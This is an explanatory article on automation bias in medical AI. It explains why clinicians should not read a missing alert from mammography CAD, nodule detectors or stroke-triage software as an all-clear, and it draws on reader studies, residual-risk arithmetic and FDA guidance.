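# When no AI alert is read as an all-clear: missing outputs in medical screening, triage and diagnosis

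## What a missing output can and cannot tell a clinician

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to look for disease in medical images, warn staff when a patient on the ward is getting worse and help decide who needs attention first. Many of these systems produce an output only when they find something. For example, a program that searches chest X-rays for lung nodules (small round growths, some of them cancers) circles possible nodules and leaves the image unmarked if it finds none. Clinicians may take an unmarked image as a sign that the patient is healthy, which is sometimes reasonable and sometimes badly mistaken. False reassurance occurs when the patient does have the disease and the missing mark lowers a clinician's suspicion or effort.

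A flag is any positive output that draws attention to a case or to part of an image, and a case without one is unflagged. Missing output is a broader term for any case in which no mark, alert, score or recommendation appears, whatever the reason.

### One unflagged scan

If a radiologist opens a chest X-ray and sees no mark from the nodule software, the scan may never have reached the software because a routing rule sent it elsewhere. The program may have crashed, or abstained because the image was too poor to process. The patient may have a problem outside the system's scope, which is the set of conditions, body parts, patients and image types for which its developers designed and tested it. A broken rib, for example, is outside the scope of a nodule detector. The software may also have examined the scan and drawn no mark because its score was below the threshold. Or it may have found a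 nodule and raised an alert that never reached the radiologist. The reason can be trivial. In the mammogram viewer that *Displaying MG CAD* documents (CAD is computer-aided detection, an older name for this kind of software), one key switches all the marks on or off.

These five scans look alike on the screen, but a clinician can infer different things from each. Testers measure a system's error rates by running it on scans from patients whose true condition they know and counting how many of the sick and how many of the healthy it flags. Those rates apply only to scans the software processed and to the disease it looks for. A score below the threshold meets both conditions, so it is evidence against a nodule. If the scan never arrived or the program failed on it, the chance of a nodule stays about where it was before, or is a little higher if very ill patients, who struggle to hold still,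 produce more of the unusable images. A clean nodule result likewise doesn't change the chance of a broken rib. The undelivered alert is the worst of the five, because the software found evidence of disease that the clinician doesn't see.

Even when the AI has analyzed a scan, a missing alert shows only that the score fell below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.40, a scan that scores 0.39 and one that scores 0.02 both appear without an alert.

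Software can send some of the missing information with the scan. DICOM is the technical standard that imaging machines and software use to exchange pictures and results. Its *Content Mapping Resource* (2026) has separate codes for "All algorithms succeeded; without findings", "Not all algorithms succeeded; without findings" and "No algorithms succeeded; without findings". According to DICOM, the code for chest software is meant to express "if and why" the summary of findings is empty. The second code is the most likely to mislead, because it means that the analysis produced no findings but had one or more failures, as defined in FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records.

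These codes deal with failed processing. They cannot help when the software never received the scan, because then there is no result to carry a code, and they do not show whether an alert reached the radiologist's phone. Even a code for complete success applies only to the analyses the system performed. DICOM's *Explanatory Information* (2024) gives the example of a chest X-ray with the summary "All algorithms succeeded; without findings". The only detection performed was for nodules, and the entry for further analyses is "Not Attempted". A clinician who saw only the summary could easily think it covered the whole chest.

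How much of this the reader sees depends on the viewing software. The viewer described in Intelerad's *Displaying CAD Marks on Mammography Images* shows a summary of findings on the image even when the CAD software has detected no abnormality, so the reader has at least some sign that a result came back.

### How much risk remains

If the software processed a scan and didn't flag it, a clinician can calculate the chance that the patient has the condition from the system's sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the system flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that have the condition.

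*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) defines sensitivity differently for readers and software. A reader's sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader recalls for further tests, while the software's is the share that it marks in the right place. The software can therefore miss a cancer by leaving the mammogram unmarked or by marking only the wrong spots.

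Write p for the base rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity, and take a large group of patients. A share p of them have the disease, and the system fails to flag a fraction 1 − s of those, so diseased and unflagged patients make up p(1 − s) of the group. A share 1 − p do not have it, and the system correctly leaves a fraction c of those unflagged, which adds (1 − p)c. The residual risk, meaning the probability that an unflagged case has the condition, is the diseased part of the unflagged total:

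residual risk = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

Test reports often give the same quantity the other way up, as the negative predictive value, which is one minus the residual risk.

The base rate matters so much because clinicians use these systems for different jobs. Screening means testing people without symptoms to decide who needs further examination, and few of them have the disease. Triage means deciding which cases staff see first, when they intend to see them all. Diagnosis means deciding which condition, if any, explains a patient's symptoms or findings, and by that stage the suspicion may be strong. The table applies one system, with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, to 10,000 patients at each of three illustrative base rates.

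| Setting and base rate | Patients with the disease | Of these, unflagged | Unflagged without the disease | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, 0.6% | 60 | 6 | 8,946 | about 0.07% |
| Triage, 15% | 1,500 | 150 | 7,650 | about 1.9% |
| Diagnosis, 50% | 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 10% |

In every row, a missing flag multiplies the starting odds of disease (the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease) by (1 − s)/c, which is 0.1/0.9, so the odds fall ninefold. One diseased patient in ten goes unflagged in every row. The residual risk differs more than a hundredfold between the top row and the bottom only because the starting odds differ. When a vendor quotes a negative predictive value from a screening population, the figure can therefore be high simply because the disease is rare. At a base rate of 0.6%, a program that never flagged anybody would have a negative predictive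 value of 99.4%.

The calculation assumes that the system ran. If it did not, no patient gets a flag, sick or healthy, so sensitivity is 0, the share of healthy patients left unflagged is 1, and the formula returns the base rate, p. A radiologist in the triage setting who assumes that an unflagged scan means a 1.9% risk is then looking at a patient whose risk is 15%. If the software instead silently skips 5% of scans at random, the residual risk across all unflagged scans in that setting rises from 1.9% to about 2.7%, and the radiologist cannot tell from an unflagged scan whether the software analyzed it.

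The other weakness is that the sensitivity, s, is an average over easy and hard cases, and a faint shadow that makes a clinician hesitate is not an average case. In *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues report data from a British mammography trial in which the software tended to fail on the cancers that readers would also miss unaided. Published sensitivities are therefore least reliable for the patients on whom a clinician most wants a second opinion. If a faint shadow carries a 15% chance of disease and the software catches only half of such lesions, the residual risk when the software gives no alert is about 8.9%, with specificity unchanged.

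### Automation bias and the error of omission

None of this shows how people behave when a machine gives no alert. Much of the early evidence on that comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automated aids sometimes failed. They described pilots using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to an omission error, in which a person fails to notice a problem or act because the aid gave no warning, or to a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong prompt despite other evidence.

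Finding out whether an aid itself causes omission errors requires comparing people with and without it on the same events. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes such an experiment with 80 undergraduates. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended the response. The experimenters told this half that the aid might miss events and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid was silent on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it.

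Overconfidence in the aid does not seem to explain the gap, since it announced 94% of events and the students who used it guessed, on average, that it had announced only about 81%. Omission errors were more common among students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies: a second crew member, training that described both kinds of error, and the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions. The training reduced commission errors, but none of the remedies made a significant difference to omission errors, perhaps because nothing prompts people to remember the advice when the aid is silent.

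People are also bad at judging how much they rely on automation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes how nearly all the pilots in a simulator shut down an engine after a false fire message. The pilots then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. That was a commission error, but it is a reason to be cautious when clinicians say that a missing mark does not influence them.

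Hospital work differs considerably from these simulators. A gauge in the red zone is easy to recognise, and students without the aid caught nearly all of the test events, but cancers on a mammogram are often ambiguous, and skilled readers miss some even without software. Still, clinical staff have noticed the same risk. Interviewees for Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* warned that people may come to treat the lack of an AI flag as a sign of low risk, particularly under pressure, even where a human expert is supposed to read every image.

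### Searching less, and dismissing what one has seen

An omission error can happen in two ways, which call for different precautions. A person may search less because they rely on the aid to do it, or they may search properly and see the sign but dismiss it because the aid did not mark it.

The flight experiments mostly concern reduced searching. A gauge in the red needs little interpretation, so a student who failed to respond had probably not looked. Skitka tested the other explanation, that people check the gauges but discount them, only for commission errors. She asked 70 students to imagine an emergency in which the computer indicated a problem with one engine and the gauges indicated a problem with the other, and told them how reliable each source was. When they could see both readings, the students generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the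 computer. She concluded that people make commission errors because they do not check, not because they discount what they find.

That conclusion may not carry over to medical images, where nobody can tell the reader how reliable a faint shadow is. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader who has noticed an ambiguous abnormality may use the absence of a mark as reassurance that the patient need not be recalled, and they cite observations of readers doing so. The software's label warned users not to dismiss a finding because the device failed to mark it. Such a warning works only if readers know that they are using missing marks as reassurance.

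Alberdi and colleagues also describe a subtler way that a missing mark can affect a decision. A reader who expects to see the software's marks in a moment may provisionally classify an uncertain case as "no recall", when the same reader working alone would have recalled the patient. If no mark appears, the provisional decision stands. The missing mark has then decided the case, even though the reader followed the prescribed procedure and reversed nothing. Alberdi and colleagues doubt that a rule could prevent this. Requiring clinicians to study the image before seeing the marks guards fairly well against reduced searching, but it does little when a clinician finds a sign and then dismisses it.

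### The case for relying on silence

Some of this reliance is reasonable. When an accurate system has examined a case, a missing flag is evidence, and ignoring it discards information. Student pilots with the aid did far worse on the six events for which it gave no alert, but on average they responded correctly to 88.67 of all 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Relying on the aid improved their overall results, though a better average would be little comfort to people harmed by a missed event.

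Clinicians also have limited attention. With the system in the table, a perfect reader would have to recheck about 1,500 unflagged screening cases to find one that the software missed, compared with 52 in triage and ten in diagnosis. It is sensible to spend less effort rechecking unflagged screening cases than unflagged diagnostic ones.

Alberdi and colleagues point out that when software produces many false marks, a missing mark can be more informative than a mark. The mammography program in their experiments had a reported sensitivity of about 90%, and in one test set it left only 27% of the normal cases unmarked. On those figures, a mark raises the odds of cancer by about a quarter, whereas the absence of marks cuts them to little more than a third of their previous level. Readers who learn from experience that most marks are false and that unmarked images are usually normal are right.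 For a related reason, the human-factors researcher Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency", which places the fault with the operator when it often lies in the characteristics of the tool.

The defence holds only under fairly strict conditions. The clinician has to know that the system processed this scan and that it looks for the disease in question, and someone has to have measured its sensitivity on patients like this one. The last condition matters because, in Alberdi and colleagues' own experiment, readers who had the software recalled fewer of the patients whose cancers it had missed than readers without it did. The remaining risk also has to be low enough for the decision. A missing flag from the system in the table can justify lowering a clinician's estimate of the chance of disease from one in two to one in ten, but for a cancer or a blocked artery, one in ten is ordinarily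 a reason to keep looking.

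## Breast screening: cancers that the software did not mark

Researchers have tested directly whether readers in breast screening miss more cancers when software has missed them first. The reader, usually a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, examines large numbers of mammograms, fewer than 1% of which show cancer, and decides which women to recall for further tests. Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds, after a reader has passed the mammogram as clear. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* cites reviews in which 16% to 27% of interval cancers had left a visible abnormality on the earlier films. Readers had overlooked some of these abnormalities and had noticed but dismissed others.

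Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs search a mammogram for regions with suspicious features, such as specks of calcium or dense masses, and put a mark called a prompt on each. The reader then decides whether the prompted region is abnormal. According to *MAMMO* (2018), the programs of the 1990s relied on image features that engineers had specified by hand. Newer AI systems learn their features from examples and give each region a suspicion score. The software described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* displays a mark only if the score is above 10, the manufacturer's default.

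If the software misses a cancer and marks nothing on the mammogram, the reader can easily take this to mean that the whole case is clear. If it marks the wrong place, the reader at least has a reason to spend time on the image.

According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret digital mammograms before they see the marks from computer-aided detection (CAD). Experiments suggest that readers find it hard to follow the warning not to dismiss findings that CAD did not mark.

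### A British trial and its sequel

Researchers at University College London wanted to know whether less qualified readers, helped by a CAD program called R2 ImageChecker, could replace a radiologist as the second reader of a mammogram. Fifty readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the program's prompts and once without, at least a week apart. On average, the prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity.

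Alberdi and colleagues then looked at the individual decisions behind that average. About 28% of the time, the same reader made a different decision on the same case. Readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman without the software tended to move towards "no recall" with it, and they showed no matching shift for the cancers. Some of this may be chance, because readers change their minds between viewings, but Alberdi and colleagues suspected that the absence of prompts was reassuring them.

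Reassurance from the software can do harm only if the woman has cancer, and the trial included too few cancers that the software had missed, about 16, to study this. The researchers therefore put together 60 new cases from the manufacturer's archive, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked ten of the cancers correctly. It had missed the other 20, marking 11 only in the wrong places and leaving nine with no marks. Twenty readers from the trial judged this set with the software's output and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% for readers with prompts in the trial.

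Either the software had misled the readers or these cancers were unusually hard to see. Alberdi and colleagues therefore showed the same films, without prompts, to 19 different readers, who recalled 68%. They also asked six senior readers to review the cancers, knowing where each one was. Based on their answers, they set aside six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram, four of which had no marks.

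| Software's output for the cancer | Cancers | Recalled by readers with software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| The same, without invisible cancers | 9 | 55% | 67% |
| No marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| The same, without invisible cancers | 5 | 33% | 54% |

With the invisible cancers excluded, overall sensitivity was 61% with the software and 73% without it. Sensitivity was 21 percentage points lower with the software for cancers that had no marks, and 12 points lower for those with marks in the wrong place. Both differences were statistically significant.

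### How much of the gap came from the missing marks

The comparison is weaker because nobody assigned the readers to the two groups at random. Alberdi and colleagues thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results. They considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it.

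The readers with software seem to have been less inclined to recall anyone. They recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped, and fewer of the healthy women. For two of the cancers that the senior readers thought were invisible, no reader with the software recalled the woman, but six readers without it recalled one and four recalled the other, presumably because something else on the film worried them. If this general reluctance explains the nine-point gap between the groups on correctly marked cancers, subtracting nine points from the other gaps leaves an effect of about 12 points for cancers with no marks and three for cancers with misplaced marks, so the effect is still largest where the software marked nothing on the mammogram. This correction is crude, since the nine-point gap could itself be chance and reluctance to recall may matter more for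 hard cancers than for easy ones.

The result for blank mammograms is also based on only five visible cancers. A statistical test across readers can be highly significant and still provide little evidence about whether five other cancers would have produced a similar gap.

Half the women in the test set had cancer, a far higher proportion than in ordinary screening. But as Alberdi and colleagues point out, both groups saw the same films, so the high cancer rate is unlikely to explain the difference between them. What readers had learned in the trial is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Each of the trial's sets contained one or two unmarked cancers and between six and 11 unmarked healthy cases, so the chance that an unmarked case was cancer ranged from one in 12 to one in four. In the new set it was at least one in three. (It was about one in two if the specificity in the researchers' text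 is right, because that figure implies fewer unmarked healthy cases than their table shows.) The researchers deliberately hid this change from the readers. Those who had sensibly learned in the trial to treat a lack of marks as a sign that a case was healthy were therefore bound to do badly.

Alberdi and colleagues caution against a simple reading of their own results. They note that research on warning systems suggests a person who fails to respond to a hazard because no alarm sounded has not necessarily made an error, since waiting for the alarm may be worthwhile overall. In their experiment, readers with the software correctly judged 94% of the healthy cases it left unmarked, compared with 88% for readers without it, a statistically significant difference. If 0.6% of women in real screening have cancer and the software performs as its test figures suggest, healthy women with unmarked mammograms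 would outnumber women whose cancers the software missed by more than 400 to one. Even a small drop in needless recalls could then spare many women an anxious wait for each additional cancer missed. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse a delayed cancer diagnosis is than a false alarm, which the experiment was not designed to determine.

### Eye tracking with current AI

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with current commercial AI in *Automation bias in action*. To avoid the problem of unequal groups, they had the same ten readers judge 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The readers came from the English screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. The AI displayed a prompt on any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was often wrong. It missed 14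 of the 40 cancers and falsely prompted 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (ten cancers found) to 39% with it (five or six). The study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the same figures.

The abstract does not separate the 14 misses into images with no prompts and images with prompts in the wrong place. At a threshold as low as 10, some of the missed cancers may well have had a prompt elsewhere on the image. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues' explanation that readers searched less when the AI "failed to highlight the correct area", which fits both kinds of image. The 32-point fall is therefore an average over all the AI misses. If the pattern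 from 2004 holds, the fall would be larger for images with no prompts and smaller for the rest. Reading times may help explain why. AuntMinnie reports a median of 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more, so readers have less time to notice a cancer by chance when there are no prompts. Cases with many prompts may also have more in them to look at.

The eye tracker counted fixations, the brief pauses in which the gaze rests on one spot. On cancers that the AI had not marked, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without. This is evidence of a lighter search, but it amounts to about one fewer fixation over half a minute, which seems small compared with the loss of nearly half of the detections. That one fixation could have landed on the cancer. Readers may also have looked straight at some of these cancers and dismissed them because the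 AI had not prompted them. The overall fixation rate does not distinguish between these explanations, which would require data on how often readers looked at the cancer itself and then decided against recall.

Readers also seem to have become more reluctant to recall in general. Specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy cases that the AI had falsely prompted, although false prompts might be expected to cause more false recalls. AuntMinnie shows one such mammogram, with prompts that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it when they worked alone, but only two did with AI. A low score beside a prompt may reassure readers much as the absence of a prompt does. But every reader used the AI in the second round, so any other change between the rounds, such as greater familiarity with the test, could also have made them less willing to recall. The researchers could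 have checked for this if half the readers had started with AI.

Hall reports that Taib and colleagues acknowledged further limits. The study used one vendor's software, included few healthy cases that the AI had correctly left unmarked, and involved readers who knew mammography well but had little experience of working with AI. With practice, such readers might learn when the software performs poorly, or they might come to trust it more.

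Long experience of reading mammograms does not seem to protect readers enough from AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A wrong suggestion influences readers more than a missing prompt does, so these figures are not estimates of the effect of missing prompts.

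Reading the images first is not a complete safeguard either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which readers formed their own opinion before seeing deliberately wrong AI advice. They wrongly revised their judgement towards that advice in 61 of 180 cases, only slightly fewer than the 65 of 180 in which readers went wrong after seeing the advice at the start. The wrong advice was again explicit, but the result is relevant to the American rule about looking before the marks appear.

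### Better accuracy with less searching

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues also used an eye tracker in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), but their result was much more favourable. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without AI that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. The researchers measured accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The radiologists' AUC rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it.

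The gain in recall decisions was less certain. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%. Neither increase was statistically significant, although the one in sensitivity came close. Reading time barely changed.

The eye-movement results are the most useful part of the study here because they resemble what Taib and colleagues found. With AI, readers' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast, down from 11.1%, while the time they spent looking at the cancer rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which it is when the AI has marked the right place, but a cancer the AI has missed lies in the part of the breast that readers now look at less. In an interview for RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers said that low AI scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through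 clearly normal cases. Gommers also warned that over-reliance on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers. The reassurance came at least partly from a score, which gives a reader more information than an unmarked image does.

The two studies used very different mixtures of cases. Gommers and colleagues averaged over all 75 cancers, whereas the 39% in Taib and colleagues' study covers only cancers that the AI missed. An average over all cancers can rise even when detection of those the AI missed falls.

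### When the gains outweigh the losses

Suppose, for example, that the AI correctly flags 90 of every 100 cancers, and that readers would find 80% of those 90 on their own and 90% with the flag. Both percentages are invented. For the ten cancers that the AI does not flag, this example uses the medians from Taib and colleagues' study, 71% without AI and 39% with it.

Without AI, readers find 72 of the 90 flagged cancers (80%) and 7.1 of the ten unflagged ones (71%), for a total of 79.1. With AI, they find 81 of the flagged cancers and 3.9 of the unflagged ones, for a total of 84.9. Total detection rises by 5.8 cancers per 100, close to the 5.5-point rise in sensitivity in Gommers and colleagues' study, though the match depends a good deal on the invented figures chosen here. Readers find nine more of the flagged cancers but miss 3.2 more of the unflagged ones.

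The balance depends on how often the AI catches the cancer. Write s for the AI's sensitivity, G for the gain in detection when it flags a cancer and L for the loss when it does not. The AI helps overall if

s × G > (1 − s) × L

and the two sides are equal when s = L / (G + L). With a gain of 10 points and a loss of 32, the break-even sensitivity is 32/42, or about 76%.

| AI's sensitivity | More cancers found among the flagged | More cancers missed among the unflagged | Net change per 100 cancers |
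|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 1.6 | +7.9 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 3.2 | +5.8 |
| 76% | 7.6 | 7.7 | about 0 |
| 65% | 6.5 | 11.2 | −4.7 |
| 52% | 5.2 | 15.4 | −10.2 |

The 65% row matches Taib and colleagues' test set, in which the AI found 26 of the 40 cancers. On these assumptions, their readers would have done worse overall with AI than without it. This is weak evidence about ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately packed the set with AI errors.

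A real product's sensitivity can fall above or below the break-even point, depending on who tests it and on which cancers. R2 ImageChecker had a sensitivity of about 90% in an earlier evaluation, but it missed between 27% and 35% of the cancers in the British trial's sets. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system working alone had a sensitivity of 83.6%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 76.1%, which is almost exactly the break-even point, to 91.2%.

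The break-even point is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. If a flag raised detection by only five points, the AI would need a sensitivity of about 86% to help overall. If a missing flag lowered detection by 12 points, the rough estimate that remains after the correction to the 2004 experiment, a sensitivity of 55% would be enough. The gain and the loss probably also depend on the AI's sensitivity. Readers who rarely see the AI make a mistake have good reason to trust it, so they may rely on it more heavily in the few cases where it fails.

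The example's prediction can be badly wrong, as an older study shows. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women who later developed interval cancers. The software marked the cancer in only 16 of the 31, a sensitivity of 52%. The table would predict a loss of ten points, but detection rose from 32.2% to 42.1% with the software. One likely reason is that readers seldom saw an unmarked mammogram that could reassure them, since the software put an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked 82% of the healthy ones. All 19 radiologists recalled more women with the software, and the share of women without cancer whom they recalled rose from 16.9% to 23.9%.

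*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish reader study, reports the opposite trade-off, with AI support lowering sensitivity by 7%, raising specificity by 28% and cutting reading time by 38%. Counting only cancers found would make the software that marked constantly look better than it was, and would leave out the Swedish readers' shorter reading time and fewer false recalls.

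### From test sets to screening programmes

All these reader studies used a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening programme would see. In an editorial quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe called the improvement in Gommers and colleagues' study "modest" and noted that people miss more targets as the targets become rarer. Readers in real screening may therefore find fewer of the unflagged cancers than readers in a laboratory, with or without AI. It is unclear whether the gap between reading with and without AI would be wider or narrower. Readers who expect almost every mammogram to be normal may easily take the absence of a mark as confirmation.

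One of the largest studies of the older CAD programs, with more than 500,000 mammograms, found no significant benefit. *MAMMO* attributes this to many radiologists either relying only on the software's output or ignoring it. Newer AI has done better. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports a prospective study in which AI significantly raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists. In the large randomised MASAI trial, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

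In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane compares the first of these successes with Taib and colleagues' result and argues that the human reading beside the algorithm explains the difference. Readers surely matter, but the worked example shows that both results can occur without any difference between readers. The same people can find more cancers in total while finding fewer of those that the AI misses. A higher detection rate in a screening programme is therefore no evidence that missing marks are harmless. To check whether they are harmless, researchers would have to compare reading with and without AI on the unflagged cancers alone.

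In double reading, a second reader makes the final decision after a first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that AI and radiologists had nearly the same sensitivity when they read first, 83.6% and 84.3%. But the final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI had read first and 90.7% when a radiologist had. Second readers may have been less willing to overrule a negative result from the AI than one from a colleague. The AI also raised many more false alarms than the radiologists, which could have made second readers more sceptical of its positive results and led them to reject some correct ones.

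The software also harms different women from those it helps. In the worked example, an unaided reader would have found the 3.2 additional missed cancers. The severity of this harm depends partly on which cancers the AI tends to miss. The software that AuntMinnieEurope describes gave higher median scores to invasive cancers than to non-invasive ones, and to high-grade cancers than to low-grade ones. If other systems behave similarly, the unflagged cancers will on average be less dangerous, which would reduce the harm but not eliminate it.

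A screening unit can tell which side of the break-even point it is on only by repeatedly measuring the software's sensitivity on its own patients. Hall quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser on Taib and colleagues' study. Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to good performance may overlook a change after an update to the AI or the mammography machine, and she recommends regular tests on a separate set of cases that represents each institution's population. Readers' own impressions would be a poor substitute. Alberdi and colleagues' readers used software that missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with about a third in the earlier trial. Ten of the 20 readers then returned a questionnaire. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion as before, and five thought its prompts had been more useful.

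## Stroke triage: a notification system used to rule out a blocked artery

When software leaves a mammogram unmarked, a reader still has the image open and can examine it. In stroke care, the software alerts a specialist, so if it misses a patient, the specialist may not know there is a scan to examine.

An ischemic stroke happens when a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain. In a large vessel occlusion, the blockage, usually a clot, is in one of the brain's main arteries and cuts off blood to a large area. Doctors can often pull the clot out through a thin tube passed up from the groin, a procedure called thrombectomy. Brain cells keep dying until blood flows again, so delays of even minutes matter. Some patients must first travel to a larger stroke center because not every hospital can perform the procedure.

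### From the scanner to the specialist's phone

In February 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized ContaCT, a notification program from the company Viz.ai that is now called Viz LVO. Innolitics' *DEN170073*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes how it works. A patient with a suspected stroke has a CT angiogram, a scan in which an injected dye makes the arteries visible. The hospital's system automatically sends a copy to a server, where the program rejects incomplete or poor-quality scans. It also checks that the dye has reached the brain and that no metal, such as an aneurysm clip, is in the way. It then finds the large arteries and measures how far the dye fills them. Dye stops at a blockage, so the program sends a notification to a specialist's phone if the filled stretch is shorter than a fixed 60 mm. The specialist can preview a compressed image on the phone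 but has to open the full scan on a workstation before making care decisions. Meanwhile, a radiologist reads the original scan as usual.

For 44 patients the program correctly flagged, the notification came an average of 7.32 minutes after the scan, compared with 58.72 minutes for a specialist to hear of the case through the usual process.

Suppose another patient has a blockage, but the dye fills 65 mm of artery before it stops. The program analyzes the scan and sends nothing, just as it would for healthy arteries or for a scan that failed the quality check. In Viz.ai's test on 300 scans, half of them with an occlusion, sensitivity was 87.8%, so about one occlusion in eight produced no notification. In its summary, FDA assumes that the ordinary route will pick up such a patient "without interruption". If everyone behaves as they would have without the software, the best guide to this patient's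 wait is the 58.72 minutes.

*How to Improve the Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke by Modern Technologies* describes an analysis of 650 scans in which Viz LVO took five minutes on average and never more than eight, so a team that has heard nothing after ten minutes can reasonably suspect that the program has finished and found no blockage. In that analysis the suspicion would usually have been right, since the negative predictive value was 95%, but it would have been wrong for 23 patients with a blockage. The program also failed to process 41 scans because of metal, movement, too little dye or unsuitable spacing between the image slices. For those patients, the lack of an alert was no evidence that the arteries were clear.

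### Why the US rule depends on what staff do

ContaCT's authorization created a new device category, defined in 21 CFR 892.2080. Under the text reproduced on FindLaw, triage software notifies a list of clinicians that an urgent scan is ready for review. It does not point to a place on the image or remove any case from the reading queue. It runs in parallel with standard care, which "remains the default option for all cases".

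On this reasoning, the software can only help, because flagged patients see a specialist sooner and unflagged patients get the same care as in a hospital without it.

The second half of that argument fails if staff change what they do for unflagged patients. An emergency doctor who used to phone the stroke specialist as soon as the scan finished may start waiting for the notification and, if none comes, leave the call until the radiologist has reported. The specialist may assume that a quiet phone means there is no reason to come in. A thrombectomy team that had begun to assemble may stand down. In each case the scan is still in the radiologist's queue, exactly as the rule describes, but the patient is worse off than if the hospital had never bought the software. (Flagged scans may also push unflagged ones further back in the queue, which is a separate problem.)

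The rule requires manufacturers to show that their software provides effective triage, and it gives a shorter time to review for prioritized images as its example of suitable evidence. It does not require them to show that the other images wait no longer.

The best evidence of benefit comes from a randomized trial by Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues. AuntMinnie's *How AI can flag critical imaging results for priority review and treatments* reports that treatment began 11 minutes sooner with the software, among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy. That average includes any treated patients whom the software missed, so it is reassuring about moderate delays. However, it excludes any patient who had no thrombectomy because nobody noticed the occlusion in time. According to Solomon (2023), in *AI Software to Detect Large Vessel Occlusion Cuts Workflow Time*, the hospitals introduced secure group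 messaging along with the software, so part of the gain may come from the whole team talking earlier. A team that waits for a notification before it starts talking would lose that part of the gain for unflagged patients.

### The FDA's warning

In April 2022, FDA sent health care providers a letter titled *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*. FDA wrote that information from real-world use suggested providers might not know what the software was for. It reminded them that these programs only prioritize scans and cannot rule out an occlusion, which may still be present in an unflagged scan. FDA added that manufacturers may not have designed or tested a given program for every artery in the brain, and told providers to check the labeling or ask the manufacturer. It warned that misuse could lead to a missed diagnosis and to injury or death. In July 2023,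 FDA updated the letter with a reference to a new performance study but left its recommendations unchanged.

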